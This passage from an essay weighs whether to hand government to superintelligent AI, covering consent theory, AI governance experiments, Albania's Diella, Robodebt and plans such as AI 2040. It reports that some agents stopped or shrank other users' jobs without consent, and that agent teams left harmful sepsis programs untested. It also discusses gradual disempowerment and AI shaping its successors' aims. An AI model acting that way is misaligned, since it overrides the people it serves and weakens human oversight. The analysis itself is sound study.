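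In a later essay, *Replies*, Kolodny calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam", reflecting partly a wish for protection from invasion by others and partly a wish not to be anyone's inferior. If he is right, Pettit's objection is much weaker here, because a system with reliably good aims wouldn't wrongly invade people's lives, and a machine isn't a person to whom one can be socially inferior. *Non-domination and democratic legitimacy* adds that Pettit makes democracy a means to freedom in a way that is open to objections. A supporter of rule by such a system could then ask whether some other means would work as well. Still, many people would rather not depend on a master's goodwill even if they were certain of it, and Kolodny's analysis doesn't show that they are confused.

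In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a perfect despot, one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", and asked what sort of human beings would grow up under him. He thought people develop their minds by dealing with public questions, and that few would bother if their opinions had no effect.

Much of this argument is about results, so supporters could answer that a superintelligence would find other ways to educate people, such as leaving them the parish council. But a council whose decisions the system could always overrule might feel like a school council that decides only minor matters. Cillian McBride, in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation*, argues that political participation is a kind of collective agency, which accounts of legitimacy based purely on outcomes explain poorly. The introduction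 to a recent handbook, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), describes a chapter that similarly argues that democracy must remain a human practice of judgement, disagreement and shared decisions.

Teslo applies this objection to AI. Even in the optimistic version of handover, she writes, people become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. She also worries about how people would remain useful to one another, since many people she met assume that machines will permanently replace human labour.

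People can influence the direction of civilisation by writing, organising and persuading others, as well as by voting. Campaigns that began with a few people helped to end slavery and win votes for women. This weakens the reply to Teslo that almost nobody decides the direction of civilisation now, since a citizen in an electorate of 40 million has only one forty-millionth of the vote to give up. Still, a superintelligence with good aims might have made the same reforms sooner and with less suffering. Teslo's objection therefore requires believing that who makes such changes matters enough to justify some delay. That seems plausible for many decisions, though probably not for abolishing slavery.

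### Could people vote for a handover?

If making better decisions doesn't give the system the right to rule, people's consent might, as a patient's consent gives a doctor the right to treat them. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) thinks the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

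People could gradually hand over power to an AI system without ever being asked whether they agree. John Locke thought that consent could be tacit. For example, a board can agree to a meeting by staying silent when its chairman proposes one. The philosopher A. John Simmons replies that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor too harmful to them. By that standard, a woman who lets an AI system choose her pension and plan her journeys hasn't agreed to be ruled by it. It also matters who makes the proposal. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who comes in through the window and proposes the meeting instead of the chairman. The board's silence wouldn't mean that it had accepted, and a technology company may have no more standing than the window washer to treat people's silence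 as consent.

A referendum would at least give people a vote on handing power to the system. Williams reports that handover is extremely unpopular with the public, so it would probably lose today. Even if it passed one day by 60 per cent to 40, on a strict consent theory the 40 per cent would still not have agreed. Democracies usually expect the losers to accept the result anyway, and one good reason to accept it is that they can try again at the next election, but a handover would remove that chance.

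Political theorists have long asked whether democracy is still required when voters would decide against it. Estlund (2019) mentions this question but does not try to settle it. German law requires democracy even then, because the constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish it.

The circumstances of the vote would matter too. David Hume compared the citizens of a state to a man carried onto a ship while he was asleep. He can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority. If a single system governed the whole world, nobody could emigrate, so the comparison would fit even better than it does for a state.

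However, a terrible alternative doesn't always cancel consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, commitments still bind people who buy health insurance and soldiers who promise to lay down their arms so that the enemy will spare them. Someone who votes for handover because she fears extinction could also be making a real choice. But the ballot would have to include the other options. Mowshowitz knows of only one way to avoid handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. If the ballot left out that option, whoever wrote it would already have made much of the decision.

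Supporters could also use Estlund's idea of normative consent. He thinks that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, it can have authority over you as if you had consented. Suppose an experienced warden is organising a sandbag line during a flood, and a neighbour refuses to join in out of spite. It seems that he should still do as she says. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong to refuse a system that could save millions of lives. But the warden's authority ends when the water goes down. Estlund also argues that rejecting democracy would be wrong partly because all qualified points of view can recognise its value. Supporters would have to show the same for the system, so they would still need to answer Estlund's original objection.

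### People who never voted

Even a unanimous vote would include only people alive at the time. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to estimate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and he argued that laws should expire after the same period.

A majority could lose its claim to speak for the population much sooner. Suppose everyone votes from the age of 18 and dies at 80, with equal numbers of people at every age, and that 60 per cent of each age group votes for handover. After t years, the share of living adults who voted for it is

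0.6 × (62 − t)/62,

which falls below half after a little over ten years. After 62 years nobody who voted is alive.

Supporters can point out that people live under old constitutions they never voted for. This is a problem for any theory that bases authority on consent, but living people can amend or replace most constitutions. In Locke's theory, an existing authority needs the consent of its new members too. Later generations might well be happy under the system, although it would have brought them up. If it would stay in power whether or not they approved, their approval wouldn't be the source of its authority.

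Consent can sometimes be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a promise, which people usually can't cancel just because they have changed their minds. But Locke held that consent can't give a ruler the power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. Mill likewise thought nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom.

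Supporters would say that an aligned superintelligence is nothing like a slave owner, since it would treat people well. Pettit would answer that an owner who treats people well still owns them. If he is right, people cannot consent to a permanent handover, even for themselves.

People could avoid these problems by keeping the ability to cancel the handover, and a system with good aims might readily agree to that, but then they wouldn't really have handed over power. If they couldn't cancel it, the system's authority over people born later would need some basis other than those people's consent. Supporters could then only argue that the system decides better, and would have to answer Estlund's question again.

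## What has happened when AI made or shaped public decisions?

No AI system has governed a country, so nobody has directly tested whether one would make better decisions. The closest evidence comes from laboratories and governments. In laboratories, AI systems have taxed simulated workers, divided money between real players and drafted statements for people who disagreed. Some governments have given software part of an official's job. The systems in these cases had very different amounts of power, and each case is relevant to only one or two of the five premises.

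### Taxing a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which workers of varying skill collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner and the workers all learn by trial and error, each adjusting to what the other does.

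One of the planner's goals was to maximise

equality × total income,

where equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one worker has everything. An economy with an income of 1,000 and an equality of 0.5 scores 500. One with an income of 800 and an equality of 0.7 scores 560, so the planner would give up a fifth of all income to get there. The researchers chose this formula, and a different one could have favoured the richer economy.

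In the first version of the work, from 2020, the planner's taxes on simulated workers scored 16 per cent higher than the alternatives, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner did well even though some of the workers had learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. That is some support for Capacity. But the advantage largely disappeared when the team tried one of the AI's tax schedules on human players. The schedule scored only about as well as Saez's formula, though it did better on a second measure that gave more weight to the poor.

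In *LLM Economist*, Seth Karten and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple workers with up to a hundred language models playing characters drawn from US census statistics. Their planner also improved on Saez's formula, and regular votes among the characters raised welfare further. The characters make the economy look more realistic, but language models have so far predicted individual people's behavior poorly, so the results still need testing on humans.

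### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues gave an AI system the goal of designing a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. Four players began each round of a game with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then determined how to share it out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and the AI system searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The researchers then tested that rule on real players.

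The AI's rule paid players mainly according to the fraction of their own coins they had put in, so a player who contributed four coins out of four got back more than one who contributed four out of ten. Players who put in less than about half got back almost nothing. Most players preferred this rule to the human-designed alternatives, which included sharing the fund equally and paying players in proportion to the number of coins they put in.

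This experiment bears on Aims because it shows a way to find out what people want without asking them to write it down. The method worked in a game where players could try both rules before voting and little money was at stake. A rule trained to win majority votes could also exploit a minority, such as the one rich player in a group of four. Koster and colleagues wrote that their results were not an argument for "AI government".

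In a 2025 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to hand out a shared resource that ran down unless people gave some back. It learned to give generously when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who had kept everything. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, which players preferred to the AI system. The rule gave people most of the benefit of the AI's discovery without letting the AI make the decisions.

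### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts statements for groups who disagree. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
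2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predicted rankings.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system produces a revised one.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were other participants with a bonus for doing well, not professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the machine would beat a skilled negotiator. The machine didn't decide anything. It bears on Information, since it helped people express what they had in common. It also bears a little on Answers, since nearly everyone found some of the statements acceptable, though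 people who agree on a statement may still not have settled what to do about the valley.

Some of the same researchers later trained language models to stand in for individual participants (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making*) and found this feasible. It would make deliberation much cheaper, but people who send a model in their place don't hear one another's arguments or change their minds. Others are building tools to help people deliberate for themselves. The handbook by Pournaras and colleagues has one chapter on an assistant that checks facts and detects contradictions, and another on helping people turn everyday experience into arguments that officials will recognise.

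### One agent for everyone, or one each?

If millions of people get their own AI agents, those agents will have to share roads, budgets and hospital appointments. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether agents would share well. Their 77 scenarios used either a single agent for all users or a separate agent for each user, in which case the agents could message one another. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, a fully booked clinic had to reschedule some patients to fit in urgent ones.

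| | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows the share of cases in which the clinic both saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who gave up the appointment. Both models are from Anthropic, but separate agents also did worse with other companies' models.

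The agents failed in different ways. As the number of users sharing a budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Trials usually scored higher when this happened, presumably because the cancelled jobs mattered less. A planner that maximised total value would similarly stop or shrink people's projects without their consent.

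These results are evidence in favour of a single decision-maker, but Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the teams. When they told every clinic agent never to pass an urgent patient on to an alternative, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. In the budget scenarios, adding a leader to rank jobs by value let Claude teams of four and eight beat the single agent, though teams of sixteen still did not. Teams that did badly under poor rules therefore sometimes did very well under better ones, as happens when people share power. The single agent also had an easier task than a real planner would, because it received every user's request directly and no user had a reason to lie.

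Agents can also interfere with one another because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different number. The most popular option attracted almost the same share of requests overall in both conditions, but different numbers spread the requests more evenly within each group. Different numbers didn't help another model, Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time. For Capacity, this is one more reason not to count copies as independent people.

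### When no agent is responsible

A ruling system would probably consist of many agents working together, so it matters whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

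No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, much as a health ministry does.

The models put more weight on lives when working alone, but a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, did not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points, so its gap on one task was not a reliable guide to its gap on the other.

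Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, or to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points, which was not statistically significant, after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving everyone a written safety specification helped, but having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

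This evidence bears on Aims because a company could test a model thoroughly, find that it gives weight to patients' interests, and then build a government from it that gives them less. The study covers only one company's models, and another Claude model judged what each agent had tested or ignored. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital short of money might prefer the team's.

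### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI system a seat in government. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid for a public contract and make tenders "100% free of corruption". Rama said the system would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, as Tirana Times reported. This is a modest argument for handing decisions to AI, since it requires only that the system be more honest than the officials it replaces.

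Diella has very little formal power. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for it. When 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement, the Constitutional Court rejected their request in November 2026, reasoning that the disputed provisions set no general rules. According to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the provisions also created no new ministry.

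The promised work on tenders has been slow. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee them. In November, Rama said a "transformed" Diella would take on part of the administration's work, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*. Later that month, Diella acted as a spokesperson, presenting a new model of centralised procurement in a video message (24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve*).

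Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August they had indicted nobody, and according to IntelliNews, Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts. There is still no evidence on whether an AI system awards contracts better than officials do. But the case illustrates a weakness in Rama's argument, because even if nobody can bribe a program, someone may be able to bribe the people who build it, choose its data or carry out its decisions.

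### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used far simpler software and had much larger effects. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a year. The program divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period and sent people a debt notice if the result didn't match what they had reported.

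Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, spends the other half unemployed on benefits, and reports everything correctly. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The program therefore calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had already agreed to repay the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

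This error was a matter of Aims as well as Information. An intelligent system would have avoided it by knowing that many people on benefits have irregular incomes, or by asking their employers. But officials had known about the problem too. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled against it in individual cases. The department didn't appeal, and carried on. The government gave way only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. The error persisted partly because the government wanted the large savings the scheme promised. Automation also allowed it to repeat the error hundreds of thousands of times before anybody stopped it.

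### Forecasting hurricanes

AI has been much more successful at forecasting hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center began working with an experimental model from Google DeepMind in June 2025. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared the forecasts for that year's Atlantic season. The DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the US government's main global weather model. The DeepMind model also did better than the centre's official forecasts, which experienced forecasters prepare using many models.

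This supports Capacity on a public question where better answers save lives. Forecasting is also unusually well suited to a machine, because meteorologists have decades of records to train it on, agree on what counts as an error, and can measure that error within days. The forecast doesn't affect the storm's path, whereas a tax planner's announcement changes what taxpayers do. The model only predicts where the storm will go. Human forecasters still issue the official forecast, and local officials decide whether to order evacuations.

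### Would people accept it?

In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI system with access to respondents' data. Across the European countries, 51 per cent were in favour, and support in Spain was 66 per cent. In the United Kingdom, 69 per cent were against, as were 60 per cent in the United States. The proposal also meant fewer politicians, which many people would welcome anyway, and it left the remaining seats to humans.

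A more recent American poll asked about something closer to handing decisions over to AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research surveyed a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults. Of these, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. These questions were about the hopeful futures that AI companies describe, not disasters. The poll also found that 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

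With a random sample of that size, chance would move these figures by only about two percentage points, but the wording of the questions could move them much further. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that one question compared people's lives under AI to those of well-cared-for "pet dogs", and two thirds rejected the idea. More people might have accepted a comparison to the patients of an excellent doctor. Some of the people who didn't reject an idea were unsure about it rather than in favour. For example, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 15 per cent were unsure and only 20 per cent welcomed it.

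The polls bear on Authority because, if the system's right to rule depended on consent, supporters of handover could not claim that Americans have given it. The polls don't measure whether AI would govern well, and opinions may change as people get used to AI.

### From a task to a government

In all these cases, people chose the goal in advance. Zheng and colleagues decided how to combine equality with income, and meteorologists wanted to predict the storm's path. A governing system would have to weigh such goals against one another, and Pournaras and colleagues observe that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for a society. They add that systems relying on data may neglect what is hard to measure, such as friendship, trust and freedom. More experiments in which people set the goal wouldn't show how well a system chooses one.

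The experiments are also very small. The largest clinic scenario had 52 agents, and the largest simulated tax system had 100 workers, who couldn't emigrate, go on strike or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues could restart their economy many times while the planner learned from its mistakes, but a real country can't restart after a bad tax.

Finally, in all these cases, someone outside the system could overrule it. Albania's prime minister can ignore Diella, and hurricane forecasters can set aside a model's prediction. Australians got their money back because a court could rule against the department pursuing them. After a full handover, the system would have final authority over both the department and the court.

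## Does the argument support rule by AI, or only advice from it?

A government can use a system's superior judgement without putting the system in charge, so even someone who accepts that it makes better decisions can ask how much power it needs. The possible arrangements differ in who sets the aims, who makes the decisions, who can overrule them and whether people could later change their minds.

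| | Who sets the aims? | Who decides? | Who can overrule? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | People | People | Voters and courts | Yes |
| Voting on aims, betting on policies | Elected representatives | Betting markets | Representatives, by changing the aims | Yes |
| AI carrying out aims set by vote | Voters | The AI | Voters, by changing the aims | While officials can still do the work |
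| Many AIs, each representing someone | Each person | The AIs, by voting or bargaining | People, if they can withdraw their AIs | Perhaps |
| Full handover | The AI | The AI | Nobody | Only if the AI agrees |

The argument for taking advice from AI doesn't need the premise of Authority, because an adviser needs no right to rule. It also depends less on the premise of Aims. An adviser with bad aims could still mislead a minister, but the minister can consult rival advisers, take its advice on floods but not on schools, or stop listening to it.

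The drawback of an advisory system is that people sometimes reject good advice. Suppose that putting the system in charge would save 100 more lives a year than taking its advice, or 5,000 over fifty years. If handing control to a system with bad aims would kill ten million people, an added one-in-2,000 risk of that outcome would cancel the gain. Supporters of a handover therefore need great confidence in the system's aims, which no one can yet reliably verify.

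### Voting on values and betting on policies

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government he called futarchy, in which people vote on values and bet on which policies would serve them. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could include income, health, leisure or anything else that officials can measure afterwards. A proposed policy would become law if market prices clearly showed that traders expected it to raise that measure.

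For example, the measure might run from 0 to 100, and someone might propose a levee. In one market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £1 for every point of welfare in ten years' time, provided the government builds the levee. If it doesn't, the market cancels every trade and returns the money. A second market works the same way for the case without a levee. If the contracts trade at £62 with the levee and £59 without it, traders expect the levee to add three points, so the government builds it. A trader who thinks the levee is useless can sell the first contract for £62 and expect to make £3.

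An AI system could take part by trading. It would make money when its forecasts were better than everyone else's and lose money when they were wrong, and nobody would have to obey it. But a system with bad aims might accept losses to push through a policy that served them. Other traders would normally profit by correcting the price, but if the system was known to be far better informed than they were, they couldn't easily tell whether its trades were deceptive or based on information they lacked.

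The prices can also mislead by themselves. Traders might expect the government to build the levee only if a forthcoming survey finds that the valley is thriving. The contract that applies if the levee is built would then be expensive because of the good news, not the levee. Officials could prevent this by deciding a few cases by lottery and letting bets stand only in those cases, but they would have to carry out some policies that traders expected to do harm.

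Futarchy leaves the choice of weights, and the disagreements about them, to politics. If representatives left the residents' attachment to their homes out of the measure, no trader would earn anything by considering it. The same is true of an AI system that carries out voted aims directly. In either case, representatives who disliked the results could change the measure, as long as officials still obeyed them.

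### Scott Alexander's five designs

Alexander's essay in defence of handover describes five ways to give AI more power than that. Parekh draws them as positions on a slider that runs from human control through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman to God. Most of the names refer to familiar institutions, which gives some idea of how each design would work.

For much of the twentieth century, the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk had founded. It usually let politicians govern, but overthrew them in 1960 and 1980. An AI with a similar role would presumably leave elected politicians in office and step in only if they threatened the constitution. The Turkish precedent is not very reassuring, because although the army gave power back after both coups, each time the country got a new constitution first, and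 politicians had to govern with the generals in mind.

President Claude suggests an AI in an existing office, with a legislature to pass laws, courts to strike down unlawful orders and voters to choose someone else. If those limits worked, citizens would keep final power, so this would not be a full handover. The limits might not work for long against a president better than any human at persuading voters and legislators.

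A Parliament of Angels would presumably consist of many well-meaning AIs that represented different people or values. They could find compromises that people had missed, but the results might not be fair. Suppose two towns can share £100 million if they cooperate. A standard solution by the mathematician John Nash gives each town what it would have without a deal, plus half of what remains. If neither would have anything without a deal, they get £50 million each, but if one would have £40 million anyway, it gets £70 million and the other £30 million. Better negotiators might reach the deal sooner, but the town that needed it less would still get more.

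The socialist Ferdinand Lassalle used "night watchman" in 1862 to mock liberals who wanted the state only to protect people and their property. A Night Watchman AI would presumably prevent violence and leave almost everything else to people, much like Bostrom's limited singleton. Parekh puts it next to God even though it would do the least governing. The placement makes sense because a watchman that people could dismiss, as voters can dismiss a president, might be unable to stop those who wanted to use violence.

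In the God design, people would stop setting aims once they were satisfied that the AI was aligned. Alexander would rather let such an AI choose its own direction and humanity's, and Teslo thinks he prefers this design too. Claude's answers in an interview with the blogger Koenfucius recommend a milder version, in which an AI ruler would accept power only if people asked and would keep intact the means of handing it back. This follows the example of Cincinnatus, the Roman who took absolute power in a crisis and then returned to his farm. But Rome got its power back because Cincinnatus chose to return it, whereas Julius Caesar, who held the same office, had himself made dictator for life.

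### The transfer in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a much more detailed plan for a partial handover. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the new plan would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

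Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It has roughly four stages:

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. They find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, they gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be, and then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of the greatest human geniuses.
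3. Very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
4. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans keep the "policy layer".

Under this division, the American president and the Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions. But if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

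Alexander gives several reasons not to simply pause forever. Arms treaties tend to break down, and China could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better technology would eventually let people train such systems on hardware a university could afford. The plan's team thinks the agreement has about an even chance of collapsing or badly weakening before 2040. Aligned AIs with the final say over weapons would remove many of these dangers.

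The division between the layers is less secure than it looks, because someone has to decide which layer a decision belongs to. If a president sends troops to the capital during a general strike, she may be keeping order or staging a coup. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides when there is an emergency, and by that definition the AI would be sovereign over policy too. Alexander answers that fully aligned AIs would still let humans run the policy layer. People's remaining power would then depend on the AIs' aims, as it would under a full handover.

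People could still change course until the transfer. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, says that the plan is meant to stay reversible and that the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. He doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. After the transfer, a government that wanted its missiles back would need the AIs to agree.

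### Would anyone still refuse the advice?

The AI Futures Project's plan gives AI power by agreement, but an AI that only advises might gain power without any agreement. According to The Washington Times (2025), Sam Altman has imagined a scenario in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world," without malice on anyone's part. AI would be so much a part of society that people depended on it without understanding it, and leaders would rely on it for every important decision because they couldn't do better themselves.

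A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a minister is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and has an adviser whose errors are independent of hers. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, they disagree on 26 questions in a hundred, and the adviser is right on 18 of those. If the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, they disagree on about 21, and the minister is right on only one. Newspapers would soon notice that her refusals were nearly always mistakes. She would have to take the blame for rejecting good advice, whereas she could blame the machine if she followed bad advice.

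People who are afraid to use a power can lose it in practice, even if they still hold it by law. British monarchs still formally approve every new law, but none has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Their power passed to politicians whom voters could remove. If ministers stopped refusing an AI's advice, voters could replace the ministers, but the new ones would have the same reason not to refuse.

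However, these odds apply only to questions with right answers. If the minister values the residents' homes more than the adviser does, the adviser's better record on flood forecasts doesn't make her wrong. She could ask for several plans, with an account of what each would sacrifice, and choose among them. This seems the best way to keep advice from turning into rule. The adviser would still have some influence, since it could omit a plan she would have preferred. Officials would also need practice at deciding for themselves, as airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills.

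### Losing control without giving it up

A careful minister might keep control of her own decisions while society as a whole lost control. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors called this "gradual disempowerment". They argued that small increases in AI's abilities could eventually deprive people of influence, even if no AI system sought power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers. If AI does these jobs better or more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, for example, but a government with an automated army would not face that risk. The effects can reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence politics and culture, and new laws and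 attitudes can then make it easier to replace people.

Competition could bring this about even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose firms in which people review every important decision produce half of an economy's output, and firms that leave decisions to AI produce the other half. If the second group's output grows by 10 per cent a year relative to the first's, the first group's share falls to 28 per cent after ten years and 13 per cent after twenty. Most economic decisions would then no longer involve a person, even though every manager who wanted to keep control had kept it.

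Countries would face the same pressure. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two started equal, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, and America could overwhelm China. These growth rates are very speculative, but even a much smaller gap would worry a defence ministry. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks a handoff is easy to oppose in principle. But he thinks organisations keep turning more of their work over to the machines because those that do so succeed.

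The argument is strongest where human review is slow and adds little. Review can pay for itself if it prevents expensive disasters or customers prefer to deal with a person. A government could require every firm to keep human review, so that no domestic competitor gained by dropping it. But a country acting alone might fall behind others, so the requirement would probably have to be international. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz praises the work of Kulveit and his co-authors but knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible.

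This kind of handoff could happen first inside the AI companies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has warned about the risk and, according to Mowshowitz, wants governments to quickly get a much clearer picture from reports on how much of the relevant work has been automated. If AI systems did most of the design and testing of their successors, they could shape those successors' aims. Ministers might then be free to reject any advice but still depend on AI advisers whose aims no person had chosen or properly checked.

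### Can people stay in control?

According to The Harvard Crimson, Dean Ball urged his audience to reject the idea that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. People who believe a handover is inevitable have little reason to prepare for anything else, so their belief could help bring it about.

In the published version of the lecture, Ball warns that governments are likely to set much of their AI policy during a series of emergencies. His example is the serious flaws that AI systems had just found in software the internet depends on. He also wants people to think about the long term. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. He begins with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on power, are enough.

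Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others. By the same reasoning, a law requiring humans to decide would achieve little by itself. Ministries would also need their own experts, advice from rival AI systems and the ability to keep working if they switched a system off. These measures would cost money every year and seem unnecessary most of the time, so governments would be tempted to cut them.

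OpenAI, Ball's employer, has since gone further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is an important concession because it suggests that good institutions might not be enough if the gap in capability grew too large. They also praise competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition may well do both, but it would also reward any company that exceeded the limit.

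Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, wants to use AI to monitor and control other AI and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world. He thinks people will lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz points out that this approach would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

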